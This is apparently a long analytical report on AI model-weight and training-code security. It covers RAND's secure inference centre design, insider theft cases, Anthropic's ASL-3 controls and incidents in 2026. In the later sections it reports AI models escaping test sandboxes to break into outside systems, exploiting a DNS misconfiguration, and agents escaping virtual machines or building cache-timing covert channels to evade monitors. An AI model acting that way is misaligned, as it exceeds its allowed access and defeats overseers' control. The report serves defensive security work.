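Training slows down more because the accelerators constantly exchange encrypted data. At these rates, a 100-day run would take roughly 110 to 115 days. The tests cover only one machine, but a frontier training run uses many, and communication between them could slow it further. Asad and Grunseid also assumed that the security works and measured only the slowdown. Nvidia's protected mode turns off detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak information, so engineers lose some of their usual ways of finding out why a program is slow.

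For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. Protected computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Gekker and colleagues note that current work concentrates on inference, although training involves equally sensitive material. That focus on inference suits RAND's design better than the Task Force's.

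### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building used only to run a trained model. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, with data diodes to control the direction of flow between them. Engineers formally verify the protocols the parts use to communicate, which means proving mathematically that the protocols obey stated rules. The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and users' queries against the most capable states.

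A simplified example shows how these ingredients could fit together, though RAND's own circuit may differ. A user types a question at a terminal outside the protected part, and a gateway turns it into plain text in a fixed format:

1. A diode carries the question inwards to a checking unit, which rejects anything in the wrong format.
2. A second one-way link carries it to the accelerators that hold the weights, and the model writes an answer.
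3. A third one-way link carries the answer to an output unit. This accepts only plain text up to a fixed length, and only one answer per question.
4. An outward diode carries the answer to the gateway, which shows it to the user.

An intruder who broke into the gateway could send questions through the inward connection but could not use it to take data out. The answers could still contain stolen data, but the rule in the third step limits how much. If the centre gives 10,000 answers a day of at most 4,000 characters each, no more than 40 MB can leave in a day. Stealing 2 TB would take 137 years, and stealing a copy shrunk 16-fold would take more than eight.

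Formal verification is valuable here because the limit on output has to hold even if an attacker controls the model or the accelerators. Engineers can plausibly prove that a small output unit never releases more than one short answer per question, though they could not prove this for the millions of lines of software in an ordinary data centre. The proof covers only the rules they wrote down, so it would not show whether a permitted answer contains hidden data or whether someone has altered the hardware.

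### What the inference centre gives up

RAND's design leaves out most of what makes a data centre flexible. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant, describes a similar approach for a data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. Comer and Young repeatedly removed unnecessary features from a generic design and ended up with fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and restricted deliveries. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

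RAND names three constraints on its design. Fixed software means staff cannot easily install a new model or correct a fault. Limited connectivity would presumably rule out most work as an agent, since the model could not browse the web or operate outside systems. Restricted physical access slows repairs, so the centre may need spare capacity. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

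| | SL5 Task Force draft | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research and training, with internal inference | Serving a finished model |
| Boundary | Two-way connection with an outbound cap | Data diodes and verified protocols |
| Software around the weights | Changes often, after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Users | Researchers and AI agents inside the company | Governments, emergency services, pilot users |
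| Main uncertainty | Training across sites, chips, vetting | Whether the whole design works as well as its parts |
| Timetable | Ready to activate by 2028 or 2029 | Design and prototyping can start now |

The boundaries differ because research and inference have different needs. Researchers need to see error messages and progress reports and to change their programs repeatedly, which ordinary two-way protocols handle well. The cap may let some data leak, but too slowly to carry the weights. An inference centre only needs to receive questions and send answers, so its designers can separate the two flows and prove more about each.

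A company could also combine the designs by training a model in a weight enclave and carrying the finished weights on an encrypted drive to an inference centre. It would then transfer weights once per model instead of once a day, which avoids the Task Force's problem with distributed training.

### What can be built now

RAND's view of whether the highest level of security is feasible seems to have reversed in two years. RAND judged in its 2024 report that internet-facing models could not be defended against the most capable states, and it described some of the measures it recommended for the highest level as not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites that report for the view that such security could take many years to achieve. In 2026, RAND wrote that secure inference centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies".

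The two judgements concern different systems. An internet-facing service accepts connections from millions of strangers and runs software that changes constantly. The inference centre has few users, fixed software and no ordinary network connection, so it lacks most of the attack routes that made the 2024 problem hard. The newer report therefore doesn't show that a company could now protect a public chatbot to the same standard.

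Its claim is also about components. Data diodes and formal methods have existed for decades, but RAND still advises interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping. Proven components can fail when combined, especially where different teams' assumptions conflict, and only attacks on a working prototype would test the combination properly.

Staffing may be the most serious unsolved problem in the Task Force's design. Only people with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Since every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, ordinary researchers would need either that clearance or an escort whenever they used one. With one escort for every ten people, 1,000 researchers would need 100 escorts.

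A private company also cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and ask whether governments need to be involved. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit monitoring, and the draft has no settled method for screening people from other countries. Most of the other protections depend on at least one of the two people in the room being honest, so better chips would not fully make up for poor vetting.

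Detecting training data designed to corrupt a model is another open problem. The draft requires screening but says current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. A corrupted model could sabotage research or try to smuggle out information. The cap would still limit how fast the model's weights could leave the network, so the main danger is to integrity.

Some gaps in the draft concern how strict the measures should be. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether commercial encryptors are good enough or companies need the stronger ones available to governments and their contractors. They also question the value of letting a company certify its own rooms, a job that a government official does for intelligence facilities. The draft includes no measures aimed at a model that tries to steal its own weights, although many of its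 measures would hinder such a model.

Waiting for answers is risky because the lead times are long. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) estimates that a company could introduce its 262 controls, which protect against organised criminals and insiders, in six to twelve months. SL5 chips would take years, because chipmakers have to include the protections before finishing the design.

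Buildings may be just as hard to change. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that studied data centre security for a year, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary standard. A company that wants to be able to reach SL5 by 2029 therefore has to choose its sites, and tell chip makers what it needs, before anyone knows whether training across those sites will be allowed.

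## Why training code is harder to isolate than weights

The SL5 Task Force's draft keeps the most sensitive weights in enclaves, but researchers write their code in the larger network around those enclaves. They have to read and edit this code, but can use a model without reading its weights. Many more people and machines therefore have copies of the code, and each copy is small enough to be taken out through almost any transfer path.

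### How the two assets differ

| | Model weights | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | About 10 MB, and far less for a single technique |
| Copies | A few, on servers | Often one per engineer, plus documents and messages |
| People who must read it | Almost none | Most researchers and engineers |
| Ageing | Newer models overtake it in months or years | Files change daily, but a good method can serve several generations of models |
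| Value of a fragment | Usually little | Sometimes most of the value of the whole |

Under a bandwidth cap that makes 2 TB of weights take two years to copy out, 10 MB of code takes just over five minutes. The idea behind the code can be smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an idea that someone can explain in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that is 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text, which would take less than a second to send under the same cap. Someone could also explain the idea in person, without using the company's network.

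Copies of code are hard to count. In Git, the most widely used system for managing code, an engineer who downloads a repository normally gets every file and the full history of changes, so 500 engineers could have 500 complete copies on their machines. The same knowledge also builds up in design documents, chat logs, abandoned experiments and drafts of conference papers. An AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may also show users code they don't have permission to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code from private repositories.

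A thief normally can't run a model with only a tenth of its weights, but a few lines of code or a photograph of a whiteboard may reveal the one change that made training cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. They give the example of the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most language models but simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training pipeline gets some protection from its size, since nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines of code.

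Weights stolen slowly can also become outdated before the transfer finishes, while code transfers too quickly for that to happen. How long the theft of code does harm depends on how soon someone invents a better method or independently discovers the same one, which can take weeks or years.

### What RAND's experts worried about

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, covers training code and the techniques and design knowledge behind it. They consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Before the workshop, participants rated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts, then compared the attacker and defence ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

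Most participants specialised in security. Only one listed AI research as a speciality, so the panel was better qualified to judge the threats than the effect of the defences on research.

The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a known flaw on an unpatched machine |
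| Misusing credentials | 3 | Finding a password in a published file |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Obtaining a secret key that the controls depend on |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Extracting restricted code through a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out secrets in friendly conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room |
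| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Planting malicious code in a software package |

The team took 38 of these from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six. Five involve watching, overhearing or talking to people, including former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

The experts rated several attacks feasible for every class of attacker, even an amateur with $1,000. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, learning secrets from former employees and compromising software packages. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a company has to deal with them even if it doesn't expect a state to target it.

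Workshop participants gave the highest priority to human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people. AI researchers are used to discussing technical problems with strangers at conferences, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. It is also easy to read information off screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts.

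### Five insight security levels

The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same attacker classes as SL1 to SL5. They also require a suitable level of weight security, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company may still choose different levels for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how.

Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds others, of which the table gives a selection.

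| Level | Networks and devices | Repositories and files | Compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; internal test models kept off the public internet | Alerts on unusual transfers | None |
| ISL2 | Encrypted connections; central management of laptops and phones | Access by role; encryption on every device that holds a copy | Informal sharing with those who need to know |
| ISL3 | Separate network zones; no personal devices or removable media | Labels that block copying to unapproved places; review of outside packages | Documented, with codewords and access lists |
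| ISL4 | Air-gapped production networks; no Wi-Fi where sensitive work takes place | Two people needed to open the most sensitive files; hidden marks that identify each copy | A separate encryption key for each |
| ISL5 | Complete isolation; no remote work | Formally verified system software | No shared staff between the most sensitive; separate suppliers |

ISL1 and ISL2 are largely good practice that many AI companies may already follow. ISL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 affect employees' private lives. Staff may have to report personal relationships, get approval for foreign travel and, at ISL5, possibly live on site. Protecting weights at the same levels would probably disrupt daily work less, because a company can restrict access to a file more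 easily than it can restrict conversation.

### Dividing what people know

The main principle of the five levels is compartmentalisation, which the CIA's task force also recommended after the theft from its development network. A company divides its know-how so that each person and system can reach only part of it. For example, it could separate new model designs from methods for preparing training data, or current products from plans for future research.

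Dividing a codebase into compartments makes it less likely that thieves will get all of it. Suppose 400 engineers can all read the whole codebase, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of having their login stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one login is stolen, and with it all the code, is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If the company creates eight compartments with 50 engineers in each, each compartment has a 22 percent chance of exposure. The chance of losing all eight in a year is 0.22⁸, or less than 1 in 100,000.

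The company still has an 87 percent chance of losing something, because the thief needs only one login to get into one compartment. The calculation also assumes that the thefts are independent and that nobody belongs to two compartments. An administrator who can open all eight compartments undoes most of the benefit. If the most valuable idea is only a few lines long, a single compartment may contain all of it.

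Compartments are hard to maintain in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this makes their own rule against working in two of the most sensitive compartments particularly difficult to follow.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding stole from Google using access the company had granted him and ordinary office software. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helped its graphics chips run machine learning efficiently, and the work required access to confidential designs.

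The *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) alleges that Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple's Notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to prosecutors, this helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because automatic filters could no longer match the new documents to the originals.

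Google already used many of the controls that security guidance recommends. It limited the files to staff whose jobs involved them, authenticated every device, and logged transfers to outside storage services. It also compared employees' login locations with their door badge scans. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance.

The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. In December 2023 Google detected a further upload to a second account. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of his work at Google, and signed a statement that all copies had been deleted. Later that month Google learned that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. As at Los Alamos, the records of the earlier activity already existed, but Google searched them only after learning this, and found the earlier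 uploads 19 months after the first one.

Training code is hard to isolate because it is compact and people need to read it to do their jobs. The files a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing were mostly design documents rather than training code, but they share these weaknesses. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at roughly 14,000 pages, with 105 documents at the core of the case. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trade secrets about Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

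If each page held 3 kilobytes of text, the 14,000 pages would come to 42 MB. Spread over the 346 days of uploads, that is an average of 11 bits per second. PDF files are larger than plain text, but even at 1,000 times that rate the theft would have stayed well under a cap of 254 kbit/s.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

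Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding asked for home confinement, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria imposed a sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, NDTV Profit reported in *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

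Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but "systematic" and "brazen" at sentencing. If the August description is fair, the case is worrying for defenders, because a better organised thief would presumably have been harder to catch.

### A recorder in a conference room

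Someone allegedly tried to collect secrets at OpenAI without touching the company's files. On 30 September 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a conference room television. These details come from the criminal complaint, as described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

Security footage had shown an engineer who wasn't authorized to use the room near it about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI added a camera, which the FBI says recorded the engineer entering and checking behind the television. Agents arrested the engineer on 9 October on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The engineer first appeared in court on 13 October.

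The complaint doesn't say what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Whatever the court decides, no firewall, data diode or bandwidth cap could detect a recorder that stores sound and is carried out in someone's pocket. Radio monitoring would also miss it unless it transmitted. Searching rooms and banning unapproved electronics from them would work better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require that ban in designated secure areas only at ISL4 and above, and ISL3 is the level meant to stop insiders.

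### Measures that suit code

Even if a company can't stop people from reading its code, it can limit how much each person reads and where the files go.

**Split repositories.** The company stores each part of the code separately and gives engineers access only to the parts they work on. An engineer working on data preparation sees that code and a description of how it connects to the rest. This limits what an attacker can see with one stolen login, but it makes some faults harder to trace, because the cause of a failed training run may be in code the engineer can't open.

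With a remote desktop, the code stays on servers inside the protected network. The engineer's laptop sends keystrokes and receives a picture of the screen, and the company blocks file transfers and copying through the clipboard. This would probably have blocked the method Ding used, because he could not have copied the text into the Notes application on his laptop. A camera can still capture whatever is on the screen.

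A remote desktop's screen image also uses a lot of bandwidth. If one desktop needs 2 Mbit/s, it uses almost eight times the bandwidth allowed by a cap that would make copying out 2 TB of weights take two years. Malware could also hide data in the image. Remote desktops for writing code therefore have to connect to systems outside the weight enclave, as in the SL5 draft, which gives the enclave its own cap.

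Monitoring software tracks how many files each person normally opens and alerts the security team when someone opens far more. If an engineer usually opens 40 files a day, a download of 5,000 stands out. But a patient thief can stay below any daily threshold. Ding's 1,000 files over 346 days averaged about three a day. The company would have a better chance of noticing a theft this slow if it counted the files each person opened outside their own project over a whole year.

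**Builds inside the protected network.** A build turns source code into a program that is ready to run. With split repositories, no engineer has all the parts, so an automated service does the work:

1. An engineer submits a change to one part of the code.
2. The service fetches the other parts, along with approved versions of outside packages from an internal mirror.
3. It assembles and tests the program, then signs it.
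4. The cluster runs the program, and the service deletes the assembled copy afterwards.

The test results and error messages sent to the engineer also need checking, because an error message can quote code that the engineer isn't allowed to see. Deleting the assembled copy matters because much AI software is written in Python and runs from readable source files, so anyone with access to the right machine could otherwise read all the code. The build service also becomes an attractive target, since it can read every part.

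At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a way to trace leaks. The company gives each person or team a slightly different version of a sensitive document, for instance with an altered setting in a training recipe. If one version turns up outside the company, the company knows whose copy leaked. The method doesn't prevent leaks, and staff need a reliable way to find the correct setting.

### The price in research speed

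RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed on whether the protection was worth the expense.

Suppose security measures slow a company's research by 10 percent, or about five weeks of progress a year. For a company that cares only about its lead over rivals, the measures are worthwhile if they prevent leaks that would save those rivals more than five weeks a year. A company that also worries about misuse might accept a larger slowdown. Both the slowdown and the time rivals would save are hard to estimate, because nobody has published good measurements of the slowdown, and a company may never learn what a rival gained from a leak.

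Sceptics can argue that the secrets will get out anyway. Researchers publish papers, and they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, bars most contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. Outsiders can also work out some techniques, such as having a model reason at length before answering, from how a product behaves. On this view, a company that slows its own research to keep an idea secret may gain only a few months.

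Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that know-how is harder to protect than weights, but say the problem is "not intractable" and that practical steps can substantially reduce the risk. They say each company has to decide which techniques deserve protection, considering how soon others are likely to discover them, rather than keep everything secret.

The sceptics' argument is strong for a simple idea that dozens of people know, but weaker for a complete codebase. A researcher who changes jobs remembers the main ideas but not 250,000 lines of tested code, so a rival has to use time and computing power to rebuild the rest. A delay of a few months can also be valuable when methods improve so quickly. The less burdensome measures, such as limiting access by role and reviewing bulk reads, are therefore easy to justify, while travel bans and on-site housing make sense only for techniques that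 a company expects to keep to itself for years.

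## Isolation in use at AI companies: measures, failures and costs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards isolated networks since 2025, although neither has put its research behind a full air gap. At first they mainly wanted to prevent theft of their model weights. In 2026 they also had to contain their own models, after some escaped from test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Each escape also revealed a possible route for stolen data, because malicious code in an imported software package has to get past the same barriers as a model trying to reach the internet.

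### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic adds stronger protections as its models become more capable. In May 2025 it introduced the third tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 limits outbound bandwidth, but most of its other controls restrict who or what can reach the weights.

An employee who needs the weights has to go through what Anthropic calls two-party control:

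1. The employee logs in with a physical security key and explains why they need access.
2. A second person approves that particular request.
3. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

If a second employee must approve each request, one stolen login is not enough to open the weights. With a time limit, an engineer who needs the weights for four hours a week has permission for only about 2 percent of the week, and the security team can treat an attempt at any other time as suspicious. However, two dishonest employees could approve each other's requests, and an honest approver who gets dozens of requests a day may stop reading the explanations.

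Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on company devices. This restriction, together with software that monitors each device for signs of attack, blocks less sophisticated malware. A list of approved programs suits staff laptops better than a cluster where users write their own programs. It would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files with an ordinary note-taking application.

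In Anthropic's repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, engineers must sign every change cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic says these rules have not slowed its engineers significantly. The rules protect the code's integrity by making it harder to slip in a change that opens a path out of the network, but they do not stop anyone from reading the code.

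Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only model weights. The company leaves training code and other know-how to its general security programme, so it could meet the standard and still have its code stolen. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum it had expected ASL-3 to require. It also planned to allow fewer exceptions to its controls.

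### The dispute over cloud hosts

Anthropic runs Claude partly on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can physically reach machines that process the weights. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security measures to stop corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Critics asked whether spies working for a cloud host with its executives' approval would count as a corporate espionage team or as sophisticated insiders.

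The critics thought these spies would be a corporate espionage team. They took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, and the policy defines the term in a footnote to the words "internal employees". On this reading, Anthropic had promised to withstand an attack that it probably couldn't.

Anthropic staff replied that the company applies the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. They also said the scenario falls outside the standard, because its definition of insiders includes people at partner companies who have authorised access. The critics objected that such a broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats Anthropic defends against, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. The employee could not explain why the policy referred to systems that process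 weights instead of the weights themselves, but offered to press for clearer wording.

The critics' reading fits the text better, but both sides considered such a theft unlikely for now. A cloud company that stole from a customer would risk criminal prosecution and losing the trust of its other customers. Anthropic also requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access logs, code review by several people and protection against their own insiders. These controls would help against a dishonest technician, but the host runs them itself, so they would offer less protection if its executives ordered the theft. Chips that keep the weights encrypted even from the host computer would offer more protection than a better definition of "insider".

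### Models that reached the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached the internet through a permitted support service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in a sandbox, a closed software environment for risky tests.

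On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a configuration error in an evaluation environment belonging to another company. A developer that outsources its testing therefore also has to check how well its suppliers isolate their systems.

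Claude also took unintended actions on outside organisations' websites, including some US government sites. These led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal tests of what its models can do and how they behave. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* mentions the suspension as part of a wider tightening of security in the industry. The suspension makes some tests less realistic. For example, a test of a model's ability to book a flight now has to use an imitation of the airline's website, and the model may behave differently if it notices.

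### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI had restricted internet access well before these incidents. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, described a policy to protect the weights by keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Employees could also work only on projects they were cleared for. Such a policy still leaves the approved connections open, and training AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) seemed to need many of them.

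By September 2026, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. The agents still had to learn to browse the web and use applications, so the company built what it calls an "offline world". From the descriptions in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, a training task would run roughly as follows:

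1. The agent gets a browser, a coding environment and other tools, all of which run inside the cluster.
2. When it searches the web, it receives results from an index of stored pages.
3. When it follows a link, it receives the saved copy of the page.
4. If it tries to contact a live website, or another agent without authorisation, the network blocks the attempt.

Using stored web pages removes an easily overlooked path out of the cluster, because requests for pages no longer leave it. The stored pages only have to travel inwards, so a company could bring them in through a data diode. However, the copy becomes outdated and contains only what somebody chose to save. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations still need it.

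Each task has its own sandbox, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still has another barrier to cross. OpenAI had already set the rule, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that compromising one task or support service must not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also wants the limits to hold when an agent deliberately and persistently tries to get around them. If they fail, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

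The first version of the offline world failed on 20 September, when a model exploited an error in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the barriers and resumed on 1 October. It explained the new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI plans to keep the rule against live internet access until better safeguards justify relaxing it, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

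The offline world has a narrower effect on theft. It restricts models and the programs they run, so it would also hinder malicious code an attacker had planted in a training task. But thousands of researchers build, change and test these environments, and a thief with a researcher's login may be able to read whatever that person can. The change therefore protects training code less than it protects weights. In August, OpenAI announced that its plans for Astra, the model whose hacking ability prompted much of this work, also included stronger encryption and other protections for the weights.

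### The links that stayed open

After the July incident, OpenAI removed many of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own training environments. Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". Each vulnerability gave the agents some limited form of internet access. OpenAI installed software patches, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors about the vulnerabilities.

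NIST's guidance describes these kinds of service as connecting to nearly everything in a cluster. Administrators can easily overlook them because people rarely think of a clock or a login server as an internet connection. A company that wants to isolate a cluster should therefore start by listing its support services and what each one has to send or receive.

Authentication can move to a server inside the perimeter that has its own copy of the user list. Logs and metrics could leave through a data diode that only lets data out, which would stop a model from browsing the web but not from sending out secrets. If malware replaced a training job's 3.2 kbit/s of progress measurements with stolen data, sending out 10 MB of training code would take about seven hours, and 2 TB of weights would take 158 years.

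OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens in these tests, TechCentral.ie reports. Some escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep programs apart on shared hardware. Others communicated between isolated tasks by altering data in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. This technique is a modern version of the covert channels Lampson described in 1973. The channel stays inside the cluster, but a task with no outside connection could use it to pass data to a task that has one.

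OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for hidden communication between agents. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Other routes may exist, so the isolation depends partly on the monitors. The company says the monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but it expects that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. It also considers complete isolation infeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

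### How close the companies are to SL3

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both rated at or slightly below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

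Anthropic acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers, and did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic told the Financial Times that defending against states needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema.

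Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, may partly explain its rating. ASL-3 leaves out insiders whom SL3 covers, so Anthropic could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still fall short of SL3.

In August 2026, RAND published 262 controls for SL3, which address 31 attack methods that it considered highly feasible. It estimated that the controls would take six to twelve months to implement, so a company that began on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. The ratings from December 2026 therefore don't show that either company is behind schedule, but they suggest that both are years away from the defences they would need against the most capable states.

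### Break-ins during 2026

Successful intrusions provide some of the better evidence about these defences. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. The technology site eSecurity Planet reported Cathedral's claim that the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

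Access to the business systems did not lead to the weights, which is the outcome a divided network is meant to produce. However, this is weak evidence that the weights would be safe from a state that spent months looking for them. Losing internal messages is also harmful, because a thief looking for a single good idea might find it there without opening a code repository.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts that the start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July. Tom's Hardware, which Harjas cites, reported that Hacktron used them to reach the internal codebase and proposed a harmless change to it as proof. The proposed change shows why Anthropic's rules on signatures and review matter. Someone who can submit code may be able to open a path out of the network for others, unless a reviewer notices.

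People can also misuse a model without stealing it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took weights or breached the core networks. The interface let people use the models without giving them the weights, as RAND had recommended, but Anthropic still needed better control over who could use it.

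### What isolation has cost

OpenAI has published more than other companies about the expense and delay that isolation causes. After the July incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then had to review each job separately to decide whether it could safely resume, and some jobs needed changes beyond the new controls. According to OpenAI, this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

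| Activity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two-week pause, announced on 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation involving Astra | Many jobs paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Paused from 20 September to 1 October |
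| Monitoring of agents | About 20 percent of the inference computing under monitoring |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. Together, the two dated pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. That figure overstates the loss because other research continued, but it also leaves out the staff time spent on migration, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Much of the migration work should not recur, but the monitoring will continue. For every 100 chips producing answers under monitoring, OpenAI needs the equivalent of about 20 more to check them. It has also set aside computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences.

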